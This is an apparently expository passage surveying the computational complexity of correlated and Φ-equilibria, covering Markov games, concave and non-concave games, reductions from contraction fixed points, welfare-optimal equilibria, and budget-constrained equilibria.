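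Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, proposed a conjecture that would remove this obstacle. By the PCP theorem, satisfying most of the constraints in some NP-complete problems is as hard as satisfying all of them. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is the counterpart for circuits with feedback loops, where finding values that satisfy all but a small constant fraction of the gates, each with a constant tolerance, would still be PPAD-hard. If the conjecture is true, the fixed-point error can be constant, logarithmically many layers are enough, and the theorem holds at accuracy N^(−c).

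OpenAI has announced a proof of PCP-for-PPAD, which would make the result unconditional. Anagnostides and colleagues say they will keep stating it conditionally until human experts have verified the proof.

Babichenko and colleagues showed that if the problem in the conjecture takes exponential time, the known n^(O(log n)) algorithm for approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games is essentially the best possible. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis made such assumptions less safe, but it doesn't affect the hardness of correlated equilibrium, which relies only on PPAD-hardness, or the bound on payoff lookups, which relies on no assumption.

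### Markov games with few players

Large strategy sets do not always make correlated equilibrium hard to approximate. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* gives an FPTAS for Markov games with a fixed number of rounds and players. A player's policy chooses an action for every state, so the number of policies is exponential in the number of states, even if players ignore earlier play. As in game trees, each player in a correlated equilibrium sees their whole recommended policy before play begins.

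The natural method is backward induction, which solves the last round first and replaces each state with its expected payoff. It fails because players can use the advice for later states when they choose earlier actions. Suppose Player 1 can stop and receive 5/4, or enter a game in which both players choose B or S:

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
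| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A mediator can produce a correlated equilibrium of this game by tossing a coin to choose between (B, B) and (S, S). Player 1's average payoff is then 3/2, so by backward induction Player 1 should enter. But if Player 1's policy is to play S, Player 1 knows that entering will yield only 1 and stops instead.

The remedy is to require a stricter equilibrium in each state. In a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, which Sylvain Sorin studied in 1998, a player who obeys the recommendation expects the same payoff whatever it is. The coin toss above is not one, and neither is the mediator's equilibrium in Chicken, where a driver expects 7 when told to dare and 4 when told to yield. Every Nash equilibrium is one, because all the actions that a player uses have the same expected payoff. Not all of them are Nash equilibria, though. If both players get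 1 for choosing the same letter and 0 otherwise, a mediator can toss a coin to pick the letter, and each player expects 1 in either case.

If the expected payoffs are known, the remaining conditions are linear. The algorithm therefore tries every combination of payoffs on a fine grid and solves a linear program for each. With two players and a spacing of 0.01, there are 10,201 combinations. With ten players there are about 10²⁰, so the number of players has to be fixed.

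The full algorithm works backwards from the last round. In each state it computes a constant-expectation equilibrium and uses the players' constant payoffs as the value of reaching that state. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently, so a player who has seen their whole policy learns nothing from the advice for one state about what the others will do in another. The advice for a later state also doesn't change the value of reaching it. The running time is S(AH/ε)^O(n) for n players, S states, H rounds and at most A actions per player, times a polynomial in the number of input digits. Earlier algorithms for correlated equilibrium in such games had 1/ε in the exponent.

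The paper also shows why this method can't do much better. If recommendations must be independent across states, finding the equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for games with two rounds. This holds for many players when ε is about 1/n, and for three players when ε is exponentially small. For a single game between two players, finding a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium is also PPAD-hard when ε is exponentially small, although the grid search is an FPTAS. These results don't apply to a mediator who correlates recommendations across states.

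### Game trees and games with private information

The Markov-game algorithm requires every player to see the current state. In a game tree with hidden information, an information set can contain nodes from different parts of the tree, so an algorithm can't solve each later part of the game separately.

The hardness proof for polytopes doesn't carry over to game trees either. In a tree, the constraints on a strategy only require that the probabilities of the actions at an information set add up to the probability of reaching it. The quadratic penalty in the proof comes from inequalities like w₂ ≤ 2w₁ and w₂ ≤ 2(1 − w₁), which don't have this form.

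Anagnostides and colleagues list game trees and Bayesian games as open in their November 2026 revision. In a Bayesian game, each player receives private information and then moves once, as in the earlier 50-card game. Nobody knows of an FPTAS for correlated equilibrium even in two-player game trees.

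## Φ-equilibria with concave and non-concave payoffs

The algorithms for low-dimensional deviations need payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy. Many games don't have this property. For example, a firm that produces more also pushes down the price it receives, so its profit is a curved function of its output. Concave games allow such curvature, provided that each additional step of the same size in any direction adds no more to the payoff than the previous one. Normal-form games and game trees are special cases with linear payoffs.

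### Why linear payoffs are easier

Suppose strategies are numbers between 0 and 1, and the deviation φ(x) = 1/4 + x/2 moves each one halfway towards 1/2. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives an expected fixed point of φ, because x and φ(x) both average 1/2. Applying φ therefore gains nothing if the payoff is linear in x. But if the payoff is −(x − 1/2)², applying φ raises it from −1/4 to −1/16.

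For any concave payoff u, the gain from a deviation satisfies

u(φ(x)) − u(x) ≤ ∇u(x) · (φ(x) − x),

where the gradient ∇u(x) lists the slopes of u at x. When u is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, so only the average of φ(x) − x matters, and this is zero at an expected fixed point. When u is curved, the gradient can be correlated with φ(x) − x. In the example, the slope is positive at 0, where φ moves the strategy up, and negative at 1, where φ moves it down.

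An ordinary fixed point avoids the problem for any payoff, because φ leaves it unchanged. Anagnostides and colleagues note that this is why the algorithm for linear correlated equilibria also works in concave games. For nonlinear deviations, ordinary fixed points are PPAD-hard to find. Convex expected fixed points, which protect against every concave payoff at once, are also PPAD-hard to find when the list must be short and the accuracy high. But a Φ-equilibrium only has to protect against the payoffs of one particular game.

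### A reduction from contractions

A function f from X to itself is a (1 − γ)-contraction if it shrinks all distances by at least a factor of 1 − γ:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖x − y‖.

The distance can come from any norm, such as the Euclidean norm or the max norm, which takes the largest difference between corresponding coordinates. By Banach's theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point. The problem Contr is to find a point x with ‖x − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

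Applying f repeatedly solves it in about ln(1/δ)/γ steps if no two points of X are more than 1 apart. For γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 690 steps. But γ and δ are given in binary, so γ can be exponentially small in the input length. For γ = 2⁻⁵⁰ and the same δ, the method takes almost 8 × 10¹⁵ steps.

In 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues reduced Contr to finding a Φ-equilibrium in a game with two players who each choose a point of X. Their payoffs are

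u₁(x, y) = −‖x − y‖ and u₂(x, y) = −‖y − f(x)‖.

Both payoffs are concave in the player's own strategy, and f itself is the only deviation for either player. Take any ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium. The proof has two steps:

1. Add up the two players' gains from applying f. The terms ‖f(x) − y‖ cancel, which leaves the average of ‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖. This is at least γ times the average of ‖x − y‖ and at most 2ε, so x and y are on average at most 2ε/γ apart.
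2. Column's gain alone, the average of ‖y − f(x)‖ − ‖f(y) − f(x)‖, is at most ε. By the triangle inequality, it is at least the average of ‖y − f(y)‖ − 2‖f(y) − f(x)‖. Since f(x) and f(y) are on average at most (1 − γ) · 2ε/γ apart, the average of ‖y − f(y)‖ is at most ε + 4(1 − γ)ε/γ, which is below 4ε/γ.

With ε = δγ/4, at least one recommended y is within δ of its image under f. For example, if f(x) = 1/4 + x/2 and the mediator recommends 0 to both players or 1 to both players, Row has no reason to apply f, but Column does because y is 1/4 away from f(x) and applying f closes the gap.

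A set containing one deviation is low-dimensional, so with linear payoffs an algorithm could find a Φ-equilibrium in time polynomial in log(1/ε). With general concave payoffs, an algorithm with that running time would also solve Contr. Moving from linear to concave payoffs rarely changes the complexity of computing an equilibrium this much.

### How hard contractions are

The evidence that Contr is hard is weaker than PPAD-hardness. Contraction problems belong to a part of PPAD that contains problems with a unique solution, and nobody has shown that Contr is among the hardest problems even in that part. But as of November 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

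Such an algorithm would also solve simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon studied in the early 1990s. In these games a token moves around a network, and at each node one of the two players or a coin toss decides where it goes next. One player wants it to reach a target. The value of a node is the probability of success under best play, which is the maximum, minimum or average of the next nodes' values. Recomputing every value from the current estimates never increases the largest error. If the game also stops with a small probability γ at each move, this update is a contraction under the max norm, but γ has to be exponentially small to avoid changing who wins.

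Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis gave an algorithm that finds the fixed point of a contraction f under the max norm with polynomially many evaluations of f, but it takes exponential time to choose where to evaluate f next. By contrast, finding fixed points of general continuous functions takes exponentially many evaluations.

Under the Euclidean norm the problem is easy. For any point c, the fixed point must be closer to f(c) than to c, so it lies on a known side of a plane. The ellipsoid method can therefore use each evaluation of f to discard half of the remaining region. Under the max norm, the points closer to f(c) than to c need not form a convex set. For c = (2, 1) and f(c) = (0, 0), the points (1.9, −1) and (0.9, 1) are both closer to f(c), but their midpoint (1.4, 0) is closer to c.

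### The payoff as the norm

In the reduction, the payoffs measure distance in the norm under which f is a contraction. If Contr is easy under a given norm, Φ-equilibria should therefore be easy to compute for the corresponding payoffs. Anagnostides and colleagues confirmed this for quadratic payoffs, which correspond to the Euclidean norm. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) when the number of players is fixed and the deviations are low-dimensional.

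It works because the gradient of a quadratic function is linear in x. Write G = −∇u, so that G(x) · (x − φ(x)) bounds the gain from φ. Since u is concave, G is monotone, meaning that

(G(x) − G(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y.

The algorithm looks for a distribution under which the average of G(x) · (x − φ(x)) is at most ε for every monotone linear G, including those that do not occur as gradients in the game. A linear G has only d(d + 1) coefficients, so the algorithm can use the ellipsoid method against hope to search for a G that makes G(x) · (x − φ(x)) larger than ε at every x. No such G exists, because for any monotone G an algorithm can find a point x* with G(x*) · (x* − y) ≤ 0 for every y in X, and setting y = φ(x*) gives G(x*) · (x* − φ(x*)) ≤ 0. The ellipsoid method uses these points to make its cuts, and the same points, suitably weighted, form the distribution.

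This search replaces the search for an expected fixed point in the nested ellipsoid algorithm, so the algorithm now nests three ellipsoid methods. The approach extends to polynomial payoffs of degree p, with a running time polynomial in d^p.

An FPTAS exists for Φ-equilibria with arbitrary concave payoffs. It reuses the iteration for expected fixed points, whose intermediate terms cancel for any payoff, not only linear ones. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average gain from φ after M steps is therefore at most 1/M. A learner who uses this iteration reaches an average Φ-regret of ε in a number of rounds polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, even if an adversary chooses the concave payoffs. The FPTAS does not solve Contr in polynomial time, since the reduction needs an ε that may be exponentially small.

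The number of players has to be fixed because curved payoffs depend on more than the mean of each player's distribution. If ten players each randomise over 100 points, there are 10²⁰ profiles to average over.

The table shows how the running time depends on the accuracy. The entries for curved payoffs assume a fixed number of players.

| Deviations | Linear payoffs | Quadratic concave payoffs | Any concave payoffs |
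|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | polynomial in log(1/ε) | polynomial in log(1/ε) | polynomial in log(1/ε) |
| **Low-dimensional** | polynomial in log(1/ε) | polynomial in log(1/ε) | FPTAS; as hard as Contr at high accuracy |
| **All swaps** | PTAS; PPAD-hard on general polytopes | PTAS; PPAD-hard | PTAS; PPAD-hard |

### Small deviations in non-concave games

Payoffs may not be concave, for example when the players' strategies are the parameters of neural networks. Such games may have no Nash equilibrium unless players randomise. Suppose Row and Column choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and Row gets (x − y)² while Column gets −(x − y)². Row always wants to be at the end farther from y and Column always wants to match x, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium.

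Coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) still exist when payoffs are non-concave, but they are NP-hard to find, even in a game with one player. That player's CCE is a distribution over the global maxima of their payoff function, so finding one means solving an arbitrary optimisation problem. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for sets Φ whose equilibria are easier to compute.

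If Φ is finite, a learner can keep its Φ-regret to order √(T log|Φ|) whatever the shape of the payoff functions. In each round, a standard algorithm assigns probabilities to the deviations in Φ. The learner starts from a point of X chosen in advance, applies deviations drawn at random with these probabilities one after another, and plays a random point from the resulting path. The gains cancel along the path, as before. With ten deviations and paths of 100 points, the learner draws from a distribution over about 10⁹⁹ possible points but only has to generate one path. The time per round is proportional to |Φ|, so the method doesn't work for infinite sets.

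For those, Cai and colleagues restricted the size of the deviations. A deviation is δ-local if it moves every strategy by at most δ. Suppose that the gradient of each payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. Over a distance δ, the payoff then differs from a straight line by at most δ²L/2. A learner can therefore treat payoffs as linear, and the resulting equilibrium has an additional error of δ²L/2. This approach works for several infinite sets of deviations:

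| Local deviations | What the player may do | Suitable learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Projection** | add a fixed vector of length at most δ, then go to the nearest point of X | gradient descent |
| **Interpolation** | move a fixed small fraction of the way to a fixed strategy | any learner with low external regret |
| **Mixtures** | use any average of finitely many given δ-local deviations | random paths, as above |

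Gradient descent here takes a small step along the payoff gradient after each round and returns to the nearest point of X. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the additional error is 0.005. If X has diameter 1 and payoffs have slopes of at most 1, the regret against projection deviations also falls to 0.005 after about 17,600 rounds. The total of 0.01 is a meaningful guarantee because a deviation of size δ could otherwise gain up to 0.1.

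A small change to the deviations can break the guarantee. A projection deviation that reaches the boundary of X slides along it. If the deviation stops at the boundary instead, an adversary can make the regret of gradient descent grow linearly in T.

### Why smaller errors are NP-hard

Cai and colleagues also proved that the error can't be much smaller than δ² if Φ contains all δ-local deviations. Even with one player who chooses a point in [0, 1]^d, an equilibrium with ε ≤ δ²/(16d²) is NP-hard to find. The proof uses the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, which is the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other. Let A be the table with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let the payoff be

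f_k(x) = xᵀAx − (1 − 1/k)(x₁ + … + x_d)².

Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the maximum of xᵀAx over points whose coordinates are nonnegative and add up to 1 is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. So f_k is positive somewhere exactly when ω is larger than k. For a triangle, ω is 3, and the point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives xᵀAx = 2/3, so f₂ = 1/6 and f₄ = −1/12 at that point.

If k is larger than ω, the origin is the only maximum, and moving closer to it increases the payoff from every point at least δ/2 away. If k is smaller than ω, the payoff at every point within δ/2 of the origin can be increased by moving to a nearby point. An equilibrium therefore puts at least half of its probability near the origin in the first case and less than half in the second. Trying every k from 1 to d gives ω to within 1, and computing ω that accurately is NP-hard.

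The gradient of f_k is zero at the origin, so any gain from leaving it comes from curvature and is of order δ². A learner who treats payoffs as linear can't detect such gains. The problem is NP-hard even when the only deviations allowed are interpolation deviations and one that shrinks strategies towards the origin.

### Proximal correlated equilibria

In concave games, gradient descent protects against much larger deviations. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, consider deviations that send x to the point x′ of X that minimises

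h(x′) + ½‖x′ − x‖²,

for some function h that need not be convex or continuous. If h is 0 at one point and infinite elsewhere, the deviation is constant. If h is 0 on a set S and infinite elsewhere, the deviation sends each strategy to the nearest point of S. A linear h gives the projection deviations above, without the limit on their size. A proximal correlated equilibrium (PCE) is a distribution from which no deviation of this kind is profitable, for any h.

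Every PCE is a CCE, but some CCEs are not PCEs. In the earlier three-action game, recommending (A, A), (B, B) or (C, C) with equal probability is a CCE. The strategies form a triangle with corners A, B and C. Moving each strategy to the nearest point on the side between A and B leaves recommendations of A and B unchanged and replaces C with the midpoint, an equal mix of A and B. A player who deviates this way gains 1/3, so the distribution is not a PCE.

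When strategies are numbers in an interval, the deviations of this kind are exactly the nondecreasing functions, so a player can't reverse the advice, for example by playing 1 − x when told x. In higher dimensions, the deviations are the gradients of convex functions, with an arbitrary subgradient chosen wherever the function has a kink.

The proof that gradient descent reaches these equilibria is short. Let M(x) be the smallest value of h(x′) + ½‖x′ − x‖² over X, and let pₜ be the point to which the deviation sends xₜ. The learner moves from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ by a step of size η along the payoff vector vₜ. Since pₜ is one of the points available when computing M(xₜ₊₁),

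M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ h(pₜ) + ½‖xₜ + ηvₜ − pₜ‖² = M(xₜ) − η vₜ · (pₜ − xₜ) + ½η²‖vₜ‖².

So whenever the deviation would have gained, M falls by η times the gain, up to a small error. M can vary by at most half the squared diameter of X, which limits the total gain. With the best step size, total regret is at most GD√T, where D is the diameter and G is the largest slope. This is the standard bound for external regret, and it holds for every h at once. The learner doesn't need to know h or compute a fixed point.

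The stronger guarantee matters in first-price auctions where at least three bidders share the highest value. In these auctions, a CCE can give the item to someone who values it less, but a PCE can't, so bidders who all use gradient descent approach efficient outcomes.

### First-order correlated equilibria

Concavity enters the argument for PCE only at the end, where it turns a bound on vₜ · (pₜ − xₜ) into a bound on actual payoffs. Without concavity, the guarantee covers gains to first order. Ahunbay (2024), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, builds an equilibrium concept on such gains. A deviation is a vector field f, which gives each player i a direction fᵢ(x) at every strategy profile x. In equilibrium, the sum over players of the average of

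fᵢ(x) · ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)

is at most about ε for every f in a chosen set, where ∇ᵢuᵢ is the gradient in player i's own strategy. The definition first removes any part of fᵢ that would take the player out of their strategy set. A player therefore has almost nothing to gain, per unit of distance, from small moves along the field. A second version removes parts of the payoff gradient instead.

Ahunbay calls the equilibrium coarse if every field is the gradient of some function h. When all players use gradient descent with the same step sizes, the sum above is the rate at which h changes along the path of play. Its average over time is the total change in h divided by the elapsed time, so the average goes to zero as play continues. Gradient descent therefore approaches the coarse equilibrium for all smooth h, at a rate of about 1/√T, if the strategy sets are regular enough, as cubes, simplices and balls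 are.

In matching pennies, the coarse conditions do not rule out cycling around the Nash equilibrium. Let x be Row's probability of heads minus that of tails, and y the same for Column. Row's expected payoff is xy and Column's is −xy, so gradient steps move the pair (x, y) in the direction (y, −x), around a circle. The uniform distribution on a circle of radius r satisfies every coarse condition, because h returns to its starting value after each full turn. The field (y, −x) is not the gradient of any function, and its gain on the circle is r². If the allowed deviations include this field, the only equilibrium left is the centre, which is the Nash equilibrium.

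For a finite set of fields that are not gradients, Ahunbay uses the standard reduction from Φ-regret to fixed points. The number of iterations is proportional to the number of fields and to 1/ε². The fixed points are easy to compute when the fields are linear.

### Expected variational inequalities

A variational inequality asks for a point x in X such that F(x) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X, where F is a given map. If F lists the negative payoff gradients of all the players, the solutions in a concave game are its Nash equilibria. Solving such inequalities is PPAD-hard in general. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, relax the problem by asking for a distribution over x such that

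E[F(x) · (φ(x) − x)] ≥ −ε for every φ in Φ.

For linear φ, the ellipsoid method against hope solves this in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), even if F is discontinuous. For quadratic φ, the problem is PPAD-hard even at constant accuracy. If φ is the only deviation in Φ and F(x) = x − φ(x), the left side is minus the average squared distance between x and φ(x), so the distribution's support must contain an approximate fixed point of φ. This F need not be monotone, unlike the gradients in a concave quadratic game.

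The guarantee a solution gives each player depends on Φ. With constant deviations in a concave game, only the sum of all players' gains from deviating has to be small, so one player might still gain if another would lose. With linear deviations, φ can act on the whole profile, and the resulting equilibrium is stricter than a correlated equilibrium. In a normal-form game, it is as if each player could choose one player, possibly themselves, and see an action newly drawn from the mixed strategy recommended to that player.

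The mediator's equilibrium in Chicken fails this test. Row can look at Column's advice instead of their own, then dare if it says to yield and yield if it says to dare. Row's payoffs in the three profiles are then 7, 2 and 7, an average of 5⅓ instead of 5.

If each φ may depend only on the player's own strategy, the same algorithm gives a local equilibrium in non-concave games. When payoff gradients change by at most L per unit of distance, a player who moves part of the way towards φ(x), by at most δ, gains at most

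δε/D + δ²L/2,

where D is the diameter of the player's strategy set. This holds for every δ, so nobody has to choose the size of the deviations in advance. The algorithm's running time grows only with log(1/ε), while the learning methods for local deviations need a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε.

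## The best equilibrium, and equilibria under feasibility constraints

The algorithms described so far return some equilibrium, and the players' payoffs can depend greatly on which one. In Chicken, the drivers' combined payoff is 10.5 in the best correlated equilibrium and 7.2 in the worst, which is lower than in any Nash equilibrium. In the worst one, the mediator recommends a crash one time in five and otherwise picks at random which driver dares.

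Economists call the players' total payoff social welfare. If the input is a payoff table, the equilibrium with the highest welfare is no harder to find than any other, because the linear program can take welfare as its objective. In games with short descriptions, finding the best equilibrium can be far harder than finding any equilibrium.

### Maximising welfare in compact games

The algorithm of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden finds some correlated equilibrium in graphical, polymatrix, congestion and scheduling games. They showed in the same paper that finding one with the highest welfare is NP-hard in all of these classes. The result for polymatrix games is due to von Stengel.

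For graphical games, the proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies a set of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each variable has a player who plays "true" or "false" and always gets 0. Each clause has a player who names one of the clause's three variables and gets 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true. Each clause player's payoff depends on only three other players, so the game's description is short.

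Suppose the formula has 1,000 clauses. If it can be satisfied, some profile has a welfare of 1,000. Every player then gets their highest possible payoff, so the profile is a correlated equilibrium. If the formula can't be satisfied, every profile, and therefore every distribution over profiles, has a welfare below 1,000. An algorithm that finds the best equilibrium therefore decides whether the formula can be satisfied. But it is trivial to find some equilibrium, because any choice of truth values gives one if each clause player names a variable that makes the clause true whenever there is one.

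The ellipsoid method against hope can't be steered towards a good equilibrium, because an objective changes the dual. The dual gains one unknown, z, an upper bound on welfare, and now requires in every profile that

weighted gain + z ≥ welfare.

The weighted gain averages zero under the original method's product distributions, so averaging the inequalities over them now shows only that z must be at least the average welfare, which may well be true already. In Chicken, take all weights equal to 1 and z = 9. Each driver then chooses by a fair coin toss, and the average welfare is 7.5, so the averaged inequality holds and gives no cut. Yet the inequality for the profile in which both yield is violated, since the weighted gain of 2 plus z = 9 is less than the welfare of 12.

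To find such violations, the algorithm must find the profile that maximises welfare minus weighted gain. If all the weights are zero, this means maximising welfare, which is already NP-hard in many compact games. When the search is tractable, the ellipsoid method finds the best correlated equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown developed this approach for all compact representations in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*.

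Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had already found two tractable cases: graphical games whose network is close to a tree, and anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others choose each action. In an anonymous game with 100 players and two actions, 200 probabilities per player are enough, one for each combination of the player's own action and the number of others who choose the first action. The players' probabilities must also be consistent with one another. In a two-player game, for example, each player's probabilities could put probability 1 on that player choosing the first action and the other choosing the second, but no distribution over action profiles matches both. The algorithm excludes such cases with further inequalities, which it finds by solving network-flow problems.

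### Doing better than the worst equilibrium

In the satisfiability game, it is easy to come close to the best equilibrium because random truth values satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) shows that no such guarantee is possible for compact games in general, since it is NP-hard even to decide whether a game has a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with higher welfare than its worst one.

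Their proof starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any profile reaches a given welfare. Say there are ten players and the target is 5. The new game gives every player one extra action and changes the payoffs:

| Players who choose the extra action | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | a tenth of the old game's welfare |
| **One** | 0.5 | 0 |
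| **Two or more** | 0.05 | 0 |

If everyone chooses the extra action, nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with welfare 0.5. No CCE has lower welfare, because the extra action guarantees each player at least 0.05. If some old profile reaches the target, each player gets at least 0.5 in the best old profile. Nobody gains by switching from it, so it is an equilibrium with at least ten times the welfare of the worst one.

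Conversely, suppose some CCE has a welfare above 0.5. Every profile that includes an extra action has a welfare of at most 0.5, so the mediator must sometimes recommend an old profile. A player who always chooses the extra action instead of obeying earns 0.5 when the mediator recommends an old profile, and never lowers their payoff otherwise. Since this deviation isn't profitable, each player must average at least 0.5 in the recommended old profiles. The welfare of these profiles therefore averages at least 5, so at least one of them reaches the target.

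The same argument works for correlated equilibria and for the payoff of the worst-off player in place of welfare. It also works for potential games, which are usually among the easiest to analyse. For approximate equilibria with an error of 1/(2n³), improving on the worst CCE by a factor of 1 + 1/n is also hard, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

When all players keep their external regret low, their play approaches a CCE in polynomial time. By the theorem, if some efficient learning rule always reached a CCE noticeably better than the worst one, simulating it would solve an NP-hard problem. Learners may still often reach better equilibria, and in some classes of games, such as those where players share the cost of a network, researchers have found dynamics that quickly reach good ones. Barman and Ligett also give an algorithm for aggregative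 games, where a player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as an industry's total output. In these games it is feasible to approximately maximise welfare minus weighted gain, which is enough to find an approximate correlated equilibrium with almost the best welfare.

Learners face an obstacle even in two-player games given as payoff tables, where linear programming finds the best equilibrium. Independent learners produce one product distribution per round, and any distribution over an n × n table is a mixture of n product distributions, one for each row. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) proves that, for any δ > 0, finding a near-best CCE that mixes at most n^(1−δ) product distributions is NP-hard when the allowed errors are a certain power of 1/n. Efficient learners therefore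 need roughly n rounds to reach such a CCE, even if they know the whole game and coordinate fully.

At coarser accuracy, the evidence for hardness depends on the planted clique conjecture, which states that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network. If the conjecture is true, finding an approximate equilibrium with near-best welfare, as a mixture of polylogarithmically many product distributions, takes n^Ω(log n) time when the errors are a suitable power of 1/log n. Without the welfare requirement, multiplicative weights reaches that accuracy in polylogarithmically many rounds.

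### The best equilibrium of a game tree

For two-player game trees without chance moves, von Stengel and Forges described the set of extensive-form correlated equilibria (EFCEs) with polynomially many linear constraints, so a linear program can find the best one. Its variables are the probabilities of pairs of sequences, one for each player, that can occur on the same path through the tree. With chance moves, the constraints can have solutions that no distribution over plans produces, like the mismatched probabilities in the anonymous game, and finding the best EFCE is NP-hard.

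The normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) follows the same pattern. *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games without chance moves and proved NP-hardness in general. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020) extended the polynomial-time result to two-player games with public chance moves, such as dice that both players see. These problems are therefore hard because of chance moves that the players observe differently, such as privately dealt cards.

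Zhang, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, turned this observation into algorithms for game trees of any size. The algorithms' running time grows exponentially only with a parameter that measures how much the players' information differs. When the parameter is large, a different method was faster in the paper's experiments. It starts from a small set of plans and adds new ones only when they would improve the solution.

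Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, classified the problem of deciding whether some equilibrium has a welfare above a given threshold:

| Equilibrium | Two players, no chance moves | Any number of players, with chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| **CE** | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
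| **EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE** | polynomial | NP-complete |
| **Agent-form CE** | NP-complete | NP-complete |

In games given as payoff tables, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium. In games given as trees, it is harder to find, unless the complexity classes ∃ℝ and PSPACE are equal. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. ∃ℝ contains the problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it lies between NP and PSPACE.

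The last row of the table shows that allowing fewer deviations does not always make the best equilibrium easier to find. In an agent-form correlated equilibrium, a player may deviate at only one information set and must follow the recommendations everywhere else. These deviations are weaker than those of an EFCE, yet finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard even for two players without chance moves, where the best EFCE can be found in polynomial time.

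A simpler version of the PSPACE proof shows where the difficulty with full correlated equilibrium comes from. It encodes the question of whether a logical formula is true for every choice of truth values. The game tests the players with one randomly chosen check, and they receive their complete plans before they know which:

1. One player's plan assigns a truth value to every variable. Another player's plan must name a part of the formula that these values make true. Since any variable may come up, the plans pass for certain only if the values satisfy the formula.
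2. For each variable, a further player must be able to repeat the values of all earlier variables, so their plan has to reveal those values.
3. The same player may also bet on the value of their own variable, with equal gains and losses, and any bet spoils the mediator's score. To prevent a profitable bet, the variable must look like a fair coin toss to someone who knows all the earlier values.

A perfect score therefore requires the mediator to recommend all 2ⁿ choices of truth values equally often, and all of them must satisfy the formula. This argument doesn't work for an EFCE, because a player who is about to bet has not seen the recommendations for the other checks.

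The construction also shows that a best correlated equilibrium can need exponentially many profiles, although every tree has some correlated equilibrium that uses only a short list of them. Cheval and colleagues had claimed that PSPACE-hardness also holds without chance moves, but withdrew the claim after finding a gap in the proof.

### Deviations that players can't afford

Advertisers in online auctions have budgets, and the cost of a bid depends on the other bids. An advertiser can't use a deviation that would exceed its budget, so an equilibrium doesn't need to make that deviation unprofitable. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) adds such constraints to the definition of a Φ-equilibrium for normal-form games.

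Each player has one or more constraints, each requiring the expected value of some function of the action profile to be at most 0. A distribution p is safe for a player if it satisfies all of that player's constraints, and a deviation is safe at p if the player's constraints hold after applying it. In a constrained ε-Φ-equilibrium, p is safe for everyone and no player can gain more than ε by a safe deviation in Φ. Deviations may replace an action with a mixture of actions, because always switching may violate a constraint when switching with some probability does not. Constrained equilibria exist if, for every p, each player has a deviation that satisfies all their constraints by some margin.

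The set of deviations now depends on p, so a mixture of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. In Bernasconi and colleagues' example, Row always gets 0, and Column gets 1 if Row plays A and Column plays B, and 0 otherwise. Both players have the same cost:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | −1/2 | 1 |
| **Row plays B** | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the mediator always tells Row to play A and tells Column to play B one time in three. The expected cost is exactly 0, so Column can't play B more often without violating the constraint, and this is an equilibrium. Always recommending B to Row and A to Column is also an equilibrium, because Column gets 0 whatever Column plays. Now let the mediator toss a coin to choose between these two equilibria. Column's payoff is 1/6 and the expected cost is −1/2. If Column always plays B, the payoff rises to 1/2 and the cost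 rises to 0, which the constraint still allows, so the mixture is not an equilibrium. The second equilibrium's expected cost is below 0, which lets Column play B more often in the first.

Without convexity, optimising becomes hard even for two players with a payoff table. For any constant α > 0, it is NP-hard to find a constrained equilibrium that achieves a fraction α of the best possible value of a linear objective, when ε is (α/s)² and s is the number of actions. Bernasconi and colleagues also identified easier cases, all for a fixed number of players:

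| Restriction | Finding a best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Fixed number of constraints** | polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε |
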